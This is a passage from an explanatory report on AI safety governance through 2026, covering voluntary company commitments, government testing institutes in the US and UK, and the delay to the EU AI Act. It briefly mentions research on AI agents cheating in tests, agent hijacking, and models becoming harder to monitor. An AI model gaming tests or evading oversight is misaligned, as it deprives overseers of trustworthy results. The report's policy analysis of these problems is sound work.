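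More teams and more enmity between them usually make the race more dangerous, so Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers, joint projects and trust-building. More surprisingly, information about where teams stand can also add to the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its closest rival is just behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Neither temptation arises when no team knows where it stands.

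That finding is about what teams know of each other's capability, so it doesn't count against transparency in general. Most safety promises are about disclosing precautions, and the model doesn't include anyone who could verify those precautions. A company that publishes impressive benchmark scores but says little about its safeguards would be giving its rivals the more dangerous kind of information.

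The percentages follow from the chosen numbers and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that enmity could differ between teams and that teams could have vague information about each other. Their race also ends when one team wins, whereas companies release AI models every few months, learn from failures and can lose customers because of them. The race model is a better guide to a decisive step, such as fully automating AI research, than to an ordinary product launch.

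### The 2023 White House promises

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and publish reports on what their models could do. No one was assigned to check whether they kept these promises, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later did so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions for each company and used only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

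The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13. These figures are averages, and scores differed widely from one promise to another.

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 companies |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% on average |
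| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average; 11 companies scored zero |
| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 companies |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 companies |

Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also advertises the model. The high score for labelling is somewhat inflated because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically, though the eight that did make them still averaged 84 per cent. The companies did worst at protecting model weights, which is expensive and wins few customers.

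To pass the question about trust and safety teams, a company had to identify such a team and document that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest total scores, but neither had published enough to show that the people responsible for safety had those resources or that authority.

Wang and colleagues gave companies no credit for practices they hadn't disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would have scored zero for it. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and there are good reasons to keep security details secret, since publishing how model weights are protected could help thieves. The scores are therefore better evidence of what outsiders could verify than of what companies did. They also can't show that the promises changed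 anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the next eight, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better.

### The Seoul commitments and the newest grades

Companies' promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Each signatory agreed to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below limits it had set. Twenty companies eventually signed. By the end of 2025, METR, which tracks the frameworks, had counted twelve companies that had kept the easiest part of the promise by publishing one, some of them late.

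A company can publish a weak framework. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Even the highest-scoring company could have reached 52 per cent by adopting the best existing practices of its peers.

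The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers practice as well as written policy. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety framework only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− |
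| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

In the Future of Life Institute's grading, four of the eight companies with an earlier grade got a lower one, and only Meta got a higher one. A one-step drop is weak evidence of decline, because the experts chose their own weights for the indicators and the institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI. Specific policy changes are stronger evidence. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from this that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

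Companies gave up the pledges that would have set them back most in a race, much as the Alder and Birch example would predict. But OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training on their own that summer, after the experts had finished gathering evidence.

### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. The company told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. After British lawmakers complained, Google said it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. But it confirmed to Time that it had given the institute access only after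 the March release.

It is reasonable to call a preview for a few hundred developers experimental, but the label is a poor excuse when anyone with an account can use the model, since a dangerous answer does the same harm whatever the product is called. Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, publishing a report on the model's dangerous capabilities the month it launched.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. That may have been true, but a company can more easily keep a promise that covers only frontier models if it also decides which models count as frontier.

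xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed the Seoul commitments and published a draft framework just in time for the February 2025 deadline. The draft applied only to unspecified future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed in May that the new deadline had passed. xAI doesn't seem to have explained the delay publicly. It launched Grok 4 in July and published the finished framework, along with a safety report on Grok 4, in August.

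Publishing the framework doesn't appear to have changed much inside xAI. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. It is much harder for a watchdog to embarrass a company into following a safety framework than into publishing one.

These lapses all involved paperwork, which costs little compared with months of testing. If the tests were complete, a company could have published the results at launch with little delay. If they weren't, the missing report hid the more serious problem of unfinished testing. Users had no way to tell whether the tests were complete when they started using the model.

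### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried something similar decades earlier. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, accidents and related subjects that its members had to adopt. For years the program had no outside inspections, and the association didn't expel members for breaking the codes.

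King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* by comparing members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They could do this because American law already required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then measured whether a factory polluted more or less than others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

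Members improved more slowly than non-members. The programme also tended to attract companies that polluted more than their peers and had the most to gain from a better reputation. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the industry's improved image while leaving the expensive work to others.

Companies that join a voluntary programme may differ from those that don't in ways the data don't capture, so comparing the two groups is risky. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for such differences and still found that plants owned by Responsible Care members polluted about 16 per cent more than comparable plants owned by non-members. But their companion study found that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds.

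A plausible explanation for the two results is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and stops production, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same holds for AI, voluntary programmes should work fairly well against failures that hurt the developer, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files, but less well against harm to people who never bought the product, such as the victims of a biological attack.

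The comparison has limits. Responsible Care covered well over a hundred companies, while a handful of frontier developers can watch one another more closely. But they also compete much harder to be first, and a chemical company rarely expects to lose its whole market because it opened a plant six months late. The biggest difference is that AI developers' performance is harder to measure. The law required every large factory to report its emissions, which allowed King and Lenox to show that members were doing badly. AI developers publish no equivalent figure, and counting past disasters reveals little about the risk of one that hasn't happened. A study as clear as theirs would be impossible for AI today, so the industry could repeat the chemical companies' failure without anyone being able to prove it.

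The chemical association later strengthened the programme, requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems from 2005.

### What voluntary promises produced

The AI promises did achieve something. Anthropic's classifiers against biological misuse came out of its own framework, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American government's testing institute examine their models directly, which no law required. In 2023, nobody knew how to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, so a detailed law might have entrenched a bad test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and aim higher than the law requires.

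The voluntary commitments gave lawmakers something to build on. The White House commitments were meant to apply only until regulations covered the same issues, and California has since required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. If no company had ever produced a framework, that requirement would have been much harder to write, and the industry could more easily have argued that it was impossible to meet.

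This is a good argument for voluntary promises as a first stage, but it doesn't show that they can replace law. The Future of Life Institute observed that five American companies published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Some of the best evidence that companies improve their frameworks comes from a period when the frameworks were about to become mandatory. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks, company policies and government institutes have all multiplied, but not as fast as companies and the public have adopted AI.

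### Trump's "morally binding" pact

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire independent external auditors to assess them, and create board committees to review the auditors' findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Trump called the pact "morally binding". Earlier that day, he had promised not to limit AI's development.

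Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the pact balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that it was wise to rely so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, wanted legal liability and regulation because the public bears the consequences when developers take risks.

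The pact originally had no deadlines, and in early November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) noted that the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies. In December, the White House published the first dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
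|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to oversee the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Say publicly which technical controls it plans, and by when |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee, which will check compliance |

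These pledges are easier to check than most of the 2023 promises, since whether a company has an auditor on 1 January is a yes-or-no question. But Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that no one has set a date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the January one by writing undemanding standards for itself. Most of the six companies already have safety teams, so forming one will cost them nothing.

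The outside auditor is the most promising part of the pact, because Responsible Care went without one for so long, but its value will depend on who sees the results. If only a board committee reads the report, Alder still can't tell whether Birch is cheating, and the banks and hospitals still can't tell which model to buy. The companies also choose and pay their auditors. Public companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets the standards for those audits, and auditors who ignore them can be punished. The pact says it "may make sense to codify these steps" eventually, so it could become a first draft of a law, as the frontier safety frameworks did.

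### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the White House meeting, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The signatories accept that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. They promise common evaluation methods, faster warnings about serious incidents and safe channels for whistleblowers.

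Sources differ on who signed the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither list. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House pact and the Paris Call, so neither agreement covers all the main competitors.

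Developers' clearest promise is to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This goes further than many earlier pledges, which focused on public release. The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently allows little outside testing could therefore change nothing and claim to comply.

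Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. How much that requires would depend on how demanding each country's standards are, and it would require almost nothing in a country without any. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak to be effective, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. Without such limits, two companies could honestly report the same dangerous result and reach opposite decisions about launching.

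### Employees ask for a joint rule

In July, people who work for the leading AI developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington for a way to slow AI. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the signers included chief executives and chief scientists. Mowshowitz later counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

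The signers believed that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. According to The AI Daily Brief, they reasoned that competition prevents any single company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace, without yet asking anyone to slow down.

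People with inside knowledge are describing the same problem that Alder and Birch face. They signed as individuals, however, and committed their employers to nothing. Their request for government action makes sense. If each company would gain by cheating, it needs a way to verify what the others are doing before it can safely agree to a limit, and the tools for that don't exist yet. A cynic could say that the request also lets executives look responsible while carrying on as before.

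The federal government had already shown that it could stop a launch. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration, with few rules and little transparency, had used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks and had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. Companies can't plan around such restrictions, and those that test carefully have no assurance that officials will treat them better than those that don't.

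By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all supported the option of slowing or pausing development, but none had specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. The Future of Life Institute objected that their support depended on well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

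## The American and British government testing institutes

Government testers could check companies' promises more independently than auditors whom the companies choose and pay. In November 2023 the United States and Britain each founded an AI Safety Institute. Both governments have since dropped "safety" from the names, which are now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

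| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10m to $11m, plus about $5m from a temporary loan | £60m, or about $80m |
| Staff | No published total; less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations |
| Legal powers over developers | None | None |
| Access to models before release | With the developer's agreement | With the developer's agreement |
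| Public reports | Halted in June 2026 | Still appearing in December 2026 |

### Checking the budgets

An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), put CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Official documents roughly support both figures. Congress's explanatory statement for its 2026 budget, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, allots the centre "up to $10,000,000", so $10 million is a ceiling. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), the money is part of $55 million for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISSI. NIST's budget office puts the figure slightly higher, at $11 million (Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*).

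UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). At $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is about $80 million, eight times CAISI's allocation.

Other figures give a smaller gap between the two budgets. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, put the British budget at almost six times the American one. It counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund as part of CAISI's budget, and its ratio is consistent with the older British figure of £66 million.

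| CAISSI's budget | UK AISI's budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $10m, the most Congress allowed | £60m | 8.0 |
| $11m, from NIST's budget office | £60m | 7.3 |
| $15m, including the loan | £66m | 5.9 |
| $15m, including the loan | £60m | 5.3 |
| $28m, requested for fiscal 2027 | £60m | 2.9 |

The $28 million in the last row is what the Trump administration asked Congress to give the centre for the year that began in October 2026. The request would more than double CAISI's budget while cutting NIST as a whole by 28 per cent, excluding projects that members of Congress had added. The administration is therefore unlikely to be trying to deprive CAISI of money. But this was only a request, and the Associated Press still gave the allocation as $10 million in November.

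UK AISI's budget fell by 9 per cent in 2026–27 and will then stay flat until 2030. DSIT says the money will "maintain current operations". The budget is still generous compared with the American one, but inflation will reduce what it buys each year, while the models UK AISI has to test are improving faster.

Staff numbers are harder to compare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff. The 2025 headcount of the field counted only 50, using a narrower definition. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, without giving a number for either. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work, including CAISI, so the centre probably has a few dozen people.

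### What the 2025 renaming changed

The American institute began by building ties with developers and other agencies. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and late that year it and its British counterpart published joint tests of one model from each company. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce on national security risks that the institute set up in November 2024. The taskforce brought together experts from across the government on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats, and by May 2026 it included more than ten agencies.

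In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that standards would no longer limit innovators, though the institute had never had the power to limit them.

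The renaming seems to have changed how the administration justified the centre's work more than the work itself. Slides from NIST (2026) list five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, helping companies deploy AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Loss of control isn't on the list. But the centre kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, and it published research on how AI agents cheat in tests, which is relevant to whether people can control them.

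The centre also published draft guidelines on running automated tests, a method for measuring how easily attackers can hijack an AI agent, and reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. American companies got gentler treatment. Their agreements let the centre share results with them confidentially so they can improve their safeguards, whereas the administration's AI plan called for published evaluations of Chinese models.

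NIST lost staff during this period, though CAISI's part of the agency lost relatively few. Positions in NIST's main research account fell 8 per cent, from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026. In the group of programmes that includes AI, they fell 3 per cent, from 385 to 373. Many of the lost positions may already have been empty, since staff did only 2,218 person-years of work in 2025 and NIST expected slightly more in 2026. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the "gutting of agencies" has undermined trust in the government's ability to oversee AI. That may be true of the government as a whole, but these figures are weak evidence that AI testers were purged.

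In a team this small, one departure can matter more than a change in the totals. In July 2026, Transformer described Paul Christiano as CAISSI's head of AI safety. OpenAI's foundation appointed him a director in September, so he has presumably left the centre.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. The White House pushed him out four days after he started. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that the reason was his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Many of the people qualified to test frontier models have worked for a developer. Letting them judge that developer's models and those of its rivals raises a fair concern, but an ordinary conflict-of-interest rule could have kept Burns away from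 Anthropic's models.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned on 20 July, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman became acting head while remaining director of NIST. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still didn't have one in November.

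While Fall was in charge, the centre's access to models grew. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the centre test their models before release, and that it had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month, Transformer reported, the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

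### The halt to public reports

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, must create a "classified benchmarking process" for AI's hacking abilities. The order also set out plans for a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before a wider release. The NSA and CISA already belonged to a taskforce chaired by CAISI, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

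A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials. The instruction came amid fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government.

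Testers have good reason to keep some results secret. If they find that a model can break into a common type of hospital server, attackers could learn from a detailed report which model to use and what to target. But the centre could have withheld the dangerous details, or waited until the hospitals had fixed the flaw. A general halt also affects reports that would not help attackers, such as a comparison of how well different models resist hijacking.

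One objection came from Senator Ted Budd, a member of the president's Republican Party. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by his office, he asked the White House to let the centre publish as far as possible. He argued that other researchers build on its findings and that American businesses had used them to avoid insecure Chinese models.

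The secrecy soon extended to the testing scheme itself, so the public cannot see the test results or the rules for the tests. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were criticising the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy as it worked with companies on secret safety measures. Officials finalised the voluntary scheme that month but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government. The administration then declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

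CAISI also had little say in the government's biggest decisions about AI models that summer. Transformer found that the centre was only peripherally involved when the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models or delayed GPT-5.6. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but presidential advisers and business leaders had more influence over the outcome. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it didn't name CAISI among the agencies involved.

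Transformer concluded that the centre had been "sidelined", and the evidence supports this. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the AI safety field, so Transformer has reason to sympathise with the centre, but the evidence for the halt to reports and the removal of Burns doesn't depend on its account. The centre kept its budget and gained agreements with three more developers, but it stopped publishing reports and had little influence over decisions about the models it tested.

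### Reporting to the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with the industry. It followed an executive order directing the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The order explains the centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

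Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force. It met the six companies that had signed Trump's September pact and agreed on the December and January deadlines for auditors and safety teams. Stan names five officials who took part in that meeting. None of them were from CAISSI, although checking whether companies have adequate controls would be natural work for the government's own testers.

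In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's work, and that officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. An informal arrangement makes this easier because it leaves few records. Suppose CAISI's testers conclude that a new model gives dangerous help with nerve agents, and a White House aide asks them to describe the risk as "moderate". Unless the centre published its reports, outside experts could not compare the wording with the test results, and only the people involved would know about the change.

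Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. The events of the summer support them on prominence. The centre is a small office that reports through NIST to the Commerce Department, far from the people who decided what to do about Mythos. Its results may carry more weight if its staff can take them directly to the White House. Close links to the head of government have not stopped UK AISI from publishing findings that are unwelcome to developers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

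So far, more evidence supports the pessimistic reading. The White House removed one director and stopped the reports before the new arrangement began. The administration had also asked for more money months earlier, so the request can't be a benefit of the new arrangement. A permanent director with relevant expertise and a return to publishing, including about American models, would make the optimistic reading much more plausible.

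### The House bill and OpenAI's request

No law establishes CAISSI, so a future administration could close it as easily as this one renamed it. In late June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, because an authorisation only sets how much it may later spend.

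The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre and proposed an amendment raising it to $100 million, which would exceed UK AISI's budget. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer's sources cited another obstacle, a House rule that capped what the committee could authorise at $20 million. Obernolte also proposed lifting a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew that proposal too. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported a larger budget and promised to work on the figure later.

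The bill would make CAISI's existence more secure, which might help it recruit. It wouldn't oblige developers to hand over models or act on the results, but it would require a study of whether the centre should have more powers and leave NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. Separate proposals for a new federal regulator would go much further.

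In early June, OpenAI called on policymakers to strengthen the centre with more money and support, the Associated Press reports. This is unusual for a company facing scrutiny, but it makes commercial sense. The alternative is a White House decision like the one that delayed GPT-5.6 later that month. A developer can prepare more easily for a test by engineers who explain their methods than for a decision that depends on which presidential adviser wins an argument. A good result from a respected government tester would also reassure customers.

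OpenAI's support is no reason to distrust CAISI. But the centre already relies on developers for access to models, and if it also came to rely on them to lobby for its budget, its leaders would have a second reason to avoid offending them.

### Britain's change of name and its grants

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the Americans renamed theirs. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This was a loss for people who worry about discrimination by AI systems, because no other public body in Britain tests frontier models on the same scale. But UK AISI kept its work on whether models behave as intended and whether people can control them. Its other research includes how AI could manipulate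 people and how to make society more resilient.

The institute now also funds outside researchers, and says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes one £5 million programme that gives each project up to £200,000. UK AISI's larger Alignment Project also draws on money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies' money achieves more when it supports research they don't control, but the institute is then raising funds from companies whose models it tests. CAISI has no grant programme of this size, and £15 million would be more than its whole allocation from Congress.

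Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025, so the British institute has also lacked a permanent head. Several of his senior colleagues used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and a similar background seems to be why Burns lost his job. The institute has priority access to publicly funded computing power worth more than £1.5 billion.

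UK AISI releases many of its testing tools for anyone to use, and it still publishes findings that are awkward for developers. In December 2026, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models were getting harder to oversee. According to Transformer, the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some too, but it shares results confidentially, so outsiders can't credit it for them.

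### Testing with the developer's consent

UK AISI's extra money gives it no power over developers. It is a directorate of a government department, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes, and no law requires a company to let it test a model. CAISI is in the same position. Its agreements give it access to models before and after release, and the companies waive their terms of service so that its staff can try to break through a model's safeguards, but a company that stopped cooperating would face no legal penalty.

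Developers have sometimes given the institutes less than they needed. Google let UK AISI see Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release, and the institute couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards before launch. It couldn't make either company wait. A developer can weaken a test without refusing it, by supplying an early version of the model or leaving the testers only a few days.

Testers who depend on consent also have to consider whether companies will give them access again. If UK AISI published a damning report on one company's safeguards, that company might offer less access next time, while more cooperative rivals would remain exposed to criticism. The institute's critical reports suggest that this risk hasn't silenced it, though readers can't tell from them what it may have softened or left out. A legal right to test would remove the problem, and the European Commission has had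 one since August 2026 under the European Union's AI Act.

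## The European Union's AI Act: delay and enforcement

The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model whether or not the developer agrees, which neither the American nor the British institute can do. It gained this power on 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, which the European Union (EU) passed in 2024 and has applied in stages. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI had postponed another large part of the Act.

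### High-risk uses and general-purpose models

The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, will have to manage the software's risks, train it on data that meets quality criteria and keep technical records that an authority can check. These duties mostly address the harms that responsible-AI teams study.

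The other track requires companies that develop general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks, which is closer to the work of a safety team.

### What the EU postponed, and why

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
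| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the text of the Omnibus, gives two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Europe's standards bodies missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

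Standards matter because the Act presumes that a company following them complies with the law. Without them, a small company selling hiring software has to work out for itself how much bias testing is enough, and may not learn that it tested too little until it is fined.

But the EU enforced its rules for general-purpose models despite missing standards. According to the European Parliament, the Commission hadn't requested standards for these models by October 2026. It relied on a code of practice instead. That is easier with a few large developers than with thousands of smaller companies, so the official reason for the delay is still partly convincing, but it can't be the whole explanation.

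Companies and governments had also pressed for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause the month before. The Commission publicly ruled one out, then proposed the Omnibus that November. The Commission knew what industry wanted, but the sequence doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change, since the standards were late either way. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation.

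Some governments wanted the amendment to add restrictions. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Slovenia supported Spain's efforts to prohibit AI from generating malicious content. The final text bans "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell a system designed for either purpose. They also may not sell a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it.

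### Changes that outlast the delay

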